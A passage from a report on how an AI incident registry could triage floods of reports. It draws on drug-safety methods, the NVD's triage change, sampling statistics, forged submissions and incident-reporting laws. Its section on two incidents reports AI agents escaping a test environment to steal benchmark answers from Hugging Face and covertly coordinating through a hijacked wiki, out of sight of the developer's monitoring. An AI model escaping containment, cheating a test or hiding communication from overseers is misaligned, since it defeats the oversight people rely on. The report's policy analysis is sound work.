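vigiRank needed less than half as much work per signal as the older method. But it produced only six signals, so its true yield could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 7% of assessments. The staff and their working methods had also changed. In addition, staff assessed only the top of vigiRank's list but everything that passed the older threshold, which favours vigiRank. Assessing only the top of a list ordered by the information component might also have given a higher yield. Caster and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gain and call for independent confirmation.

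The test also couldn't show how many signals lay further down the list, because nobody read that far.

An AI registry could copy the principle more easily than the numbers. Caster and colleagues expect the best results from refitting the model to each new database, but that requires a history of confirmed signals, which AI registries don't have. Some of the model's variables may not transfer either. A benefits algorithm used by only one government can't draw reports from four countries, even if it harms many families.

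### The database that stopped analysing everything

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to treat every report alike, but now has to choose between them. Its staff "enrich" CVE records by adding details such as severity scores. NIST, which runs the database, reports in its notice of the change that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026), which works out at about 29% a year. Staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year before.

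On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers have already exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. Other entries still appear in the database, but with the label "lowest priority" and no date for enrichment. It also moved the whole backlog of entries published before 1 March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. The backlog contained no flaws from the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, because staff had always dealt with those first.

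NIST also no longer routinely calculates its own severity score for a flaw if the organisation that numbered the flaw has supplied one, and it reanalyses a changed entry only if the change materially affects the analysis. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, explained the decision at a security conference that day. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," he said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

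In *The NVD Course Correction*, Sivesind (2026) describes two years of concern and frustration among security teams, and considers the new policy a fundamental change in how companies will have to manage vulnerabilities. A hospital that depends on a specialised program outside the three priority groups may now have to work out for itself which versions are affected, or pay someone else to do it.

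NIST admits that its criteria may miss high-impact flaws, and it lets anyone request enrichment by email. These requests help when somebody already knows that a flaw is important, but they do little for flaws whose importance nobody has noticed, and triage misses those most easily.

The three criteria, though, depend on what attackers have done and where the software runs, so a sender can't raise a report's priority by writing it better. But a sender can still choose which software to report on, and the NVD rated several of the invented SQLite flaws critical three months after the change. Reports therefore still need to be checked for truth, whatever order they are analysed in. Evidence of attacks is the most reliable of the three criteria, but it usually arrives only after someone has been attacked.

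An AI registry could adopt similar rules by giving priority to reports of confirmed harm and reports about systems used in hospitals, schools or public services. It would need data on where companies have deployed their systems, which is often as hard to get as usage data.

### What language models can judge

Language models can take over some of the reading. MIT's pilot study found that they code AI incidents about as consistently as people do on narrow questions. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a language model that its staff can use to summarise side effects, among other tasks. The FDA has also built REN Bench, which compares the output of language models with the agency's own data, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026).

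A summary helps only if it keeps the inconvenient details. If the son's report about the heart medicine mentions that a doctor changed his mother's prescription the week before, omitting that would make the chatbot look more clearly at fault.

Judging whether a product caused the harm is much more difficult. Before the current generation of language models, Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed what programs could do at each stage of handling drug reports. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (twice their product, divided by their sum) and reaches 1 only if a program makes no mistakes:

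| Task | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Copying facts from a source document into the report | 0.36 to 0.91, depending on the fact |
| Deciding whether a reaction is serious | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| Recognising anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | 0.76 |
| Separating reports with enough information to assess from the rest | above 0.80 |
| Judging whether the drug caused the reaction | 0.71 |

The FDA's own programs did best at finding reports that contained too little to assess. Ball and Dal Pan suggested using the programs for that task first, with people checking the results.

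Even so, the FDA's safety reviewers didn't trust a program that judged causes. If it only changed the order of their reading, they would still have to assess every report, and if it discarded reports, they might miss an important one. They also doubted that questions about cause have clear answers. When three experts sorted reports by whether the drug was at least a possible cause, all three agreed on only 61% of them. The reviewers did welcome a program that finds duplicates, because they could quickly verify each match.

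Newer systems have come closer to the experts. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among four agents. One searches the medical literature, one checks the drug's label, one decides whether the reaction is something a doctor could observe or measure, and one weighs up the case. The agents assessed 1,562 pairs of drug and reaction from 215 FDA reports. They used the Naranjo scale, a list of ten questions whose points add up to a verdict of doubtful, possible, probable or definite.

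The verdicts matched those of human experts for 79.4% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. Calling every pair doubtful would have matched 55.5%. Lopez and colleagues compare this result with three earlier studies. A 2025 study found that general-purpose models reasoned inconsistently about COVID-19 vaccines. One 2026 study used medical language models and reached 63.3% agreement. Another raised agreement from 45% to 72% just by adjusting how randomly the model chooses its words. The studies used different reports and methods, so their figures can't be ranked. Still, a 27-point gain from adjusting one setting is a good reason to test any model on the registry's own reports.

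For triage, the most relevant result is how well MARCA would separate pairs worth a closer look from the rest:

| | Experts: possible or probable | Experts: doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| MARCA: possible or probable | 500 | 102 |
| MARCA: doubtful | 195 | 765 |

Registry staff who read only the first row would see 72% of the pairs the experts thought worth considering and 12% of the doubtful ones.

These rates are probably optimistic. The agents wrote the reasoning, but it was turned into points by a junior assessor who had apparently also drafted the experts' verdicts. One report also supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. MARCA ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, which newer models have since surpassed, so today's systems might reason better.

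But no model can supply facts that nobody recorded. Drug reports to the FDA rarely give a start date for treatment. MARCA and the experts agreed in 96.8% of cases on whether the reaction came after the drug, mostly because both gave zero points for "unknown". They also both gave every pair zero on five of the ten questions, including whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. That counts as perfect agreement, although the scores provided no information. One of the earlier models guessed the timing from context, and its agreement with experts on timing was no better than chance. MARCA's main weakness was in finding other explanations for a reaction, where its kappa was only 0.27.

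AI incident reports are often just as sparse. If a user doesn't know which version deleted a folder, or whether another program was running at the time, a language model can still write a confident paragraph about the cause with no basis. It would do better to list the missing details and ask the user for them.

Models may be more reliable at checking whether a problem is already known. MARCA's answers matched the experts' 89.3% of the time on the question that depends mainly on whether the drug's label lists the reaction. This check lets staff leave known problems for later. A program could similarly compare a new complaint about an AI system with the faults its developer has already acknowledged.

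### A filter and a random sample

Suppose the fictitious registry uses a filter that marks 80% of the reports that matter and wrongly marks 10% of the others, slightly better than MARCA's rates:

| | Matter | Don't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter marks | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Filter rejects | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Staff who read the 135 reports the filter marks find 40 that matter, four times as many as they would find by reading 200 at random. They also have time left to read another 65. The filter is clearly worth having, even though its F1 score is only 0.43.

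Staff can estimate how many real cases the registry is missing by reading 65 reports drawn at random from the 865 that the filter rejected. Reading the 65 that came closest to passing would probably turn up the most real cases this week, but staff would never see the reports the filter ranks lowest and so could not estimate the total.

Suppose they find nothing important. If a share *p* of the rejected reports matters, the chance that none of the 65 does is (1 − *p*)^65. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 4.5%, or 39 of the 865 reports. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer:

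3 ÷ 65 × 865 = 40

So after one clean sample, the registry can say with 95% confidence only that the filter missed no more than about 40 reports that week, as many as it found. This isn't much comfort. With the ten missed reports assumed here, a clean sample would occur in 46% of weeks. After ten clean samples in a row, the limit is much lower:

3 ÷ 650 × 865 = 4 missed reports a week

If the filter misses ten important reports a week, the staff will almost certainly find at least one in ten weeks of checks. They are more likely to find seven or eight in total. If they find eight, they would estimate that the filter misses 10.6 a week, with a range of about 5 to 21, and that it catches between 66% and 90% of important reports. They can also read those eight reports to learn what the filter overlooks.

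Adding up ten weeks of counts makes sense only if neither the filter nor the reports have changed. During a flood, the reports can change within months, as they did at curl. A registry should restart the count whenever it changes the filter, and look at recent weeks separately.

Staff can also sample more heavily where a filter is likely to fail. Suppose all ten missed reports are among 50 written in a language the filter handles badly. If staff take 20 of their 65 reports from those 50, their chance of missing all ten drops from 46% to less than 1%. They then have to weight the results, because they have read a larger share of those 50 than of the rest.

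People make mistakes too. In Uppsala Monitoring Centre's podcast *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, head of research Niklas Norén explains that reviewers who have to check too many false matches grow numb and miss real duplicates. At the fictitious registry, 70% of the marked reports don't matter. If the staff grow numb and overlook a quarter of the 40 that do, they find only 30. The registry could measure how often staff miss important reports by occasionally mixing in old reports whose importance it already knows.

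If unimportant reports rise from 950 to 1,600 a week, the filter will wrongly mark 160 of them. Those and the 40 important reports will fill all 200 places, leaving no room for the random sample just when the reports are changing fastest. It would be safer to reserve some places for the sample, even though staff would then leave some marked reports unread.

### When a forgery looks better than the truth

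Completeness was a reasonable guide to which reports to read first when filling in a report took effort. Even then, Bergvall and colleagues warned that the presence of information doesn't make it accurate. A program can now fill in every field with no human effort, so completeness is a less reliable guide.

Suppose again that 100 of the week's 1,000 reports are forgeries, and that each scores 1.0 for completeness. If 13% of the 900 honest reports (117) are well documented, as in VigiBase, forgeries make up 46% of the well-documented reports, although they are only 10% of the total. If the honest reports all come from consumers and only 4% are well documented, the forgeries' share rises to 74%. The report from the son who can't say when his mother stopped taking her medicine, or what dose she was on, scores 0.45 and is queued behind all the forgeries.

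A ranking like vigiRank's is harder to distort by accident but no harder to manipulate deliberately. A program could file a dozen complete reports with written accounts and recent dates, and falsely claim that they came from several countries. Only 11 false reports gave system D a high PRR, so the forged pair could also be disproportionate and would probably score close to the maximum.

The rule for grave events is the easiest to exploit, since claiming a death takes one sentence. If all 100 forgeries included that claim, they would take up half of the staff's reading time. Staff can reduce the damage by replying to the sender, searching for a public record of the death, or making some other quick check before anyone studies the whole report.

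During triage, a report should therefore earn points only for details that someone has confirmed. Staff can run the input that supposedly crashes a program, replay an agent's task, or ask the developer whether a conversation took place at the stated time.

This creates a new problem, because the developer often holds the only log. If unconfirmed reports lose points, a company could lower the ranking of complaints about itself by not answering them. A fairer score would rise when evidence confirms a report, fall when evidence contradicts it, and stay the same when nobody has been able to check it. A report from someone who got a call in a cloned voice and has no log would then rank below a confirmed report, but not below a well-written fabricated one.

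Random samples are harder to manipulate because no choice of words improves a report's chance of being drawn. A sender can only make the pile bigger. If the rejected pile grew from 865 to 8,650 reports a week, a clean sample of 65 would be consistent with up to about 400 missed reports instead of 40, and staff would need to read 650 to be as sure as before.

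## What should a registry ask for, and from whom?

A registry can shape the reports it receives through the questions on its form. Drug agencies treat a report as valid only if it has four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspected product and at least one suspected reaction. The bar is low, since an age or sex can be enough to identify a patient, and initials or a profession can be enough to identify a reporter. If any of the four is missing, the drug company holds the report back from the regulator while it tries to find out more.

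"Identifiable" is supposed to mean that someone could verify that the patient and the reporter exist. But a program can easily invent both. The four criteria therefore exclude reports with too little information to use, but not well-formed false ones.

Valid reports travel between companies and agencies in a standard electronic format called ICH E2B(R3). The receiving computer checks each message against fixed rules and accepts or rejects it, so staff never see a malformed report. The format also has codes for why a field is empty, such as that the sender asked and couldn't find out, that nobody asked, or that the sender is withholding the answer for privacy. An AI registry would benefit from copying these codes. The registry can fix its form if many users leave the version blank because nobody asked them for it, but only the developer can help if they looked and couldn't find it.

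### Five questions for an AI report

An AI registry needs rough equivalents of the four criteria, plus a question about evidence:

| Drug safety | AI registry | The report about the heart medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Who or what suffered harm, or nearly did | The sender's mother, aged 71 |
| Product | System, version and deployer | A chatbot in its developer's own app, version unknown, used on the evening of 3 March |
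| Reaction | What the system did and what followed | It told her to stop taking her tablets, and she did |
| No equivalent | Evidence, such as a log or an input that repeats the fault | None |
| Reporter | Who sent the report, and who or what wrote it | Her son, with help from another chatbot |

The form must accept "unknown" or "none" as an answer to the questions about product and evidence. Almost half of the incidents in MIT's tracker have no known developer, so a form that required one would turn away many victims of cloned voices and fake images. Their reports can't contribute to any product's PRR, but they can still show that a type of scam is spreading. The form should also ask for the time of use, because the developer can often use it to look up the version.

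The registry could offer four answers to the question about authorship: a person wrote the report, a person wrote it with AI help, a program wrote it and a person checked it, or a program filed it unchecked. It should use the answer only to choose the report's queue. If the answer also lowered the report's priority, people would stop answering honestly, as they did at curl.

The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is much longer. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, on matters such as the severity of the harm, the people affected and the economic sector. The OECD designed it so that governments could compare incidents across borders, and the European Commission wants its own reporting rules to align with it. A company's compliance department can answer 29 questions, but someone typing on a phone after a bad experience may give up. Staff or a language model can later use the person's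 written account to fill in many of the fields left blank.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form for outside researchers who test AI systems. The form has fields for the system's version, a session identifier, how to reproduce the flaw, how often it occurs and which of the developer's policies it violates. Further questions appear only if someone has suffered harm or the flaw is a security vulnerability. This branching would suit a general registry too, since the son would see five questions and a researcher perhaps fifteen. The paper also proposes a shared centre that passes each report to every developer whose models may have the same flaw, and legal protection for people who test in good faith.

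### Who has to report by law?

Several laws now oblige AI companies to report their worst incidents to a government:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | National market surveillance authorities | Not routine |
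| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | Not routine |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report |

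Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one aim of Article 73. But a provider has to report only when it has established that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Drug companies report harms they only suspect a drug caused, and disproportionality analysis needs many such reports. Article 73 will probably produce a few well-investigated cases instead, which are useful for finding causes but not for calculating ratios.

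The Commission had expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. An amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 covers only those systems, so it is unlikely to bring in many reports before then. The guidance was still on the Commission's list of work for 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and no final version seems to have appeared.

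Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies. Its reporting deadline is vague, but a voluntary code of practice gives providers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's template for these reports, filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

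### Two incidents that tested the thresholds

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether state law required OpenAI to report this. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

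The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met all these conditions. They also object that a company often can't tell whether the conditions hold until someone has investigated, even though the purpose of a report is to prompt an investigation. Even a legally required report needs little more than a date and a brief summary.

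The EU's rules seem to reach further. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, and they note that OpenAI informed the AI Office. But they warn that the Act may not cover future incidents. One reason for doubt is that the duties under Article 55 begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to a model it had never released.

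OpenAI also filed a report with the Commission about agents that had taken over a disused German wiki. Over two months, the agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown any measurable harm, so the incident doesn't clearly fall under any of the code's deadlines. The Commission won't disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. A registry that accepts reports only from developers would have had to wait for OpenAI to learn about the takeover from the researchers.

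Neither the EU nor any of the three states appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. In November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). California's first yearly summary may include a count, but the threshold is so high that it could be zero.

### The bills in Congress

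The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. H.R. 9333 would create a voluntary reporting scheme at NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database. Deborah Ross introduced the bill in the House on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it that month. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. H.R. 9333 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. A predecessor also cleared the committee in 2024 but never became law.

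The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST set up a national database of AI flaws, or adapt an existing one, and support standard ways to report them, including automated ones. It defines a flaw much as Longpre and colleagues do, as conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone intends or suffers harm. A program that tests a chatbot all night could find thousands of such flaws. The bill asks NIST to develop ways to rank them but sets aside no money for this, and the agency has already stopped trying to add detail to every entry in the database it now runs.

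A rival bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about incidents such as a model trying to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. Penalties could reach $2 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. In return, the bill would keep material that a developer created only to prepare a report from being used as evidence against that developer, according to PolicyRisk. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would prevent states from imposing new reporting duties.

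Overlapping laws can also create duplicates. An incident like the Hugging Face breach could soon lead to separate reports in Brussels, California, New York and Illinois. US cybersecurity already has at least 45 reporting requirements spread across 22 federal agencies. Governments that intend to share reports would need a common case number, like the one Kiguba and colleagues recommend for drug reports.

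### Separate channels for separate senders

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine US industries. They found that systems rarely manage both to help an industry learn and to hold companies to account, because people are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. One solution is to run several channels. The US aviation regulator, for example, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff. An AI registry could start with four:

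| Channel | Senders | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Developers and deployers | Brings in logs and internal incidents | Companies read the thresholds narrowly |
| Confidential | Employees and contractors | Reveals what a company hasn't reported | Depends on trust |
| Public | Users, victims, journalists, researchers | Reveals harms that developers missed | Many thin or false reports |
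| Bulk | Automated reporters | Measures how often a system fails a test | Many trivial findings |

Mandatory reporting can change behaviour. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. But some of these reporting laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

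The best-known confidential channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, removes the names and, with some exceptions, keeps the reports from being used in enforcement. A railway version attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of the 23 later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and already disclose little. The EU has opened a whistleblower tool for tech workers that doesn't depend on their employers' agreement (Fortune, 2026).

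Confidential reporting is safer than anonymous reporting when a registry is flooded, because staff who know who sent a report can call the person, check the story and then delete the name. If the report is anonymous, they can't tell whether a real person sent it. However, some employees will report only anonymously, so a registry that refuses anonymous reports will lose some of its most valuable ones.

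A registry can use a bulk channel to ask automated reporters for facts that no victim could supply, such as the exact inputs and the number of attempts. Suppose a program puts 10,000 questions to a chatbot and gets 40 dangerous answers. If the program reported these through the public form, they would look like 40 incidents. A single batch report would instead show a failure rate of 0.4%, which the registry could compare with the next version's rate on the same questions. The batch also includes a measure of exposure, though only for test questions. The registry should keep it out of the incident statistics because nobody was harmed.

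Channels also help the fictitious registry use its staff better. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports a week: 5 mandatory, 15 confidential, 380 from the public and 600 automated findings in 12 batches. If staff pick 200 at random from a single queue, they will read, on average, four of the 20 mandatory and confidential reports and 76 of the public ones. With separate channels, they can read all 20, check five random findings from each batch (60 in total) and still read 120 public reports. They return any batch in which a checked finding proves false. A batch in which half the findings are false has only about a 3% chance of passing.

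A program can still pose as 600 members of the public. Honest operators need a reason to use the bulk channel, such as faster replies or public credit. Dishonest operators will use the public form anyway, so the form needs other protection.

### What would each brake cost honest reporters?

Requiring proof works well for software bug reports because a maintainer can run the input that supposedly causes a crash, but it can backfire for AI incidents. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 weekly reports are forgeries and only 30% of the 900 honest reporters saved a log. If the registry requires a log, only 270 honest reports remain, but all 100 forgeries can stay because a program can forge a log for each. Forgeries then make up 27% of the accepted reports instead of 10%. A link to the conversation on the developer's site is better evidence, since an outsider can't easily fake it. But someone could still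 have staged the conversation, and not every honest user will have such a link.

Rate limits take little work to run but are easy to evade. If each account may send five reports a week, a program with 20 accounts can send 100, while a law firm with one account needs eight weeks to report the cases of 40 real clients. Apple's limit on open reports delayed a report of a serious flaw. A registry could reduce such delays by letting senders who have reached the limit replace a waiting report with a more urgent one.

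A refundable deposit would make mass forgery cost money, but perhaps not enough to deter it. At $20 per report, the 11 false reports that create a signal about system D would require $220 in deposits, and the 230 that hide system A's signal would require $4,600. A company with a product to protect could easily afford either. An honest user might wait 40 weeks for staff to review the report and return the money. Many reports, including the son's, can never be confirmed or disproved. If the registry refunds those deposits, a careful forger loses nothing, but if it keeps them, the son loses his money because he has no log. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl but thought it a hostile step for an open project. No incident registry seems to have published a test of refundable deposits.

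A registry could instead rely on senders' track records. If about one report in ten checks out, it could score each sender like this:

Score = (confirmed reports + 1) ÷ (checked reports + 10)

A newcomer scores 0.10, someone with eight confirmed reports out of ten scores 0.45, and someone with none confirmed out of 20 scores 0.03. The worst senders can therefore triple their score by opening a new account. Lowering the score for newcomers would stop this, but it would also lower the scores of most victims, who report only once. HackerOne already rates its users, yet much of the junk sent to curl came through it. Track records are probably most useful in the bulk channel, where the same companies report week after week and have reputations to protect.

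Withholding cash rewards deters few people from reporting harm they have suffered, but incident registries already pay nothing, so they can't gain by ending a bounty as curl did. Asking people who report a problem to propose a fix suits open-source software, because anyone can edit the code. Google still pays for security improvements while its programme for vulnerability reports is closed. But proposed fixes also need checking, as one from Anthropic's scan of curl did. A registry can't expect fixes from users of a commercial chatbot, because they can't change the software.

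### Should anyone be allowed to report?

Supporters of open submission argue that nobody knows in advance who will notice a problem. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added information to another 7% from other sources. In an emergency department, patients and their families helped identify incidents, although staff identified more. Knowledge of an AI failure may be spread even more widely among users, deployers and developers. California's law accordingly lets members of the public report critical safety incidents too.

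Those who want to accept reports only from verified reporters can cite the invented SQLite flaws, which took up days of other people's time, and the fact that 11 reports are enough to create a false signal. Wei and Heim favour wide coverage, but they also warn that low thresholds can swamp a system, especially with product complaints unrelated to safety.

Checking reporters' professional credentials or identity documents would not show whether an incident happened, and either check would keep some people from reporting. Requiring credentials would exclude most people who use chatbots. It would not guarantee better reports either, since consumers in Denmark and Norway document side effects more fully than physicians there. Checking identity documents would make it harder for one person to run 54 accounts, but it would also frighten off an employee who fears dismissal or a teenager who has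 told nobody about a chatbot conversation.

The SQLite case suggests that a registry could accept reports from anyone but withhold an official number, a severity rating and a place in the public statistics until someone has confirmed the main facts. The fabricated SQLite flaws caused harm after they had received CVE numbers and severity ratings that other companies' software relied on. The registry would still have to publish some warnings before confirmation, when waiting could lead to deaths, and label them clearly as unconfirmed.
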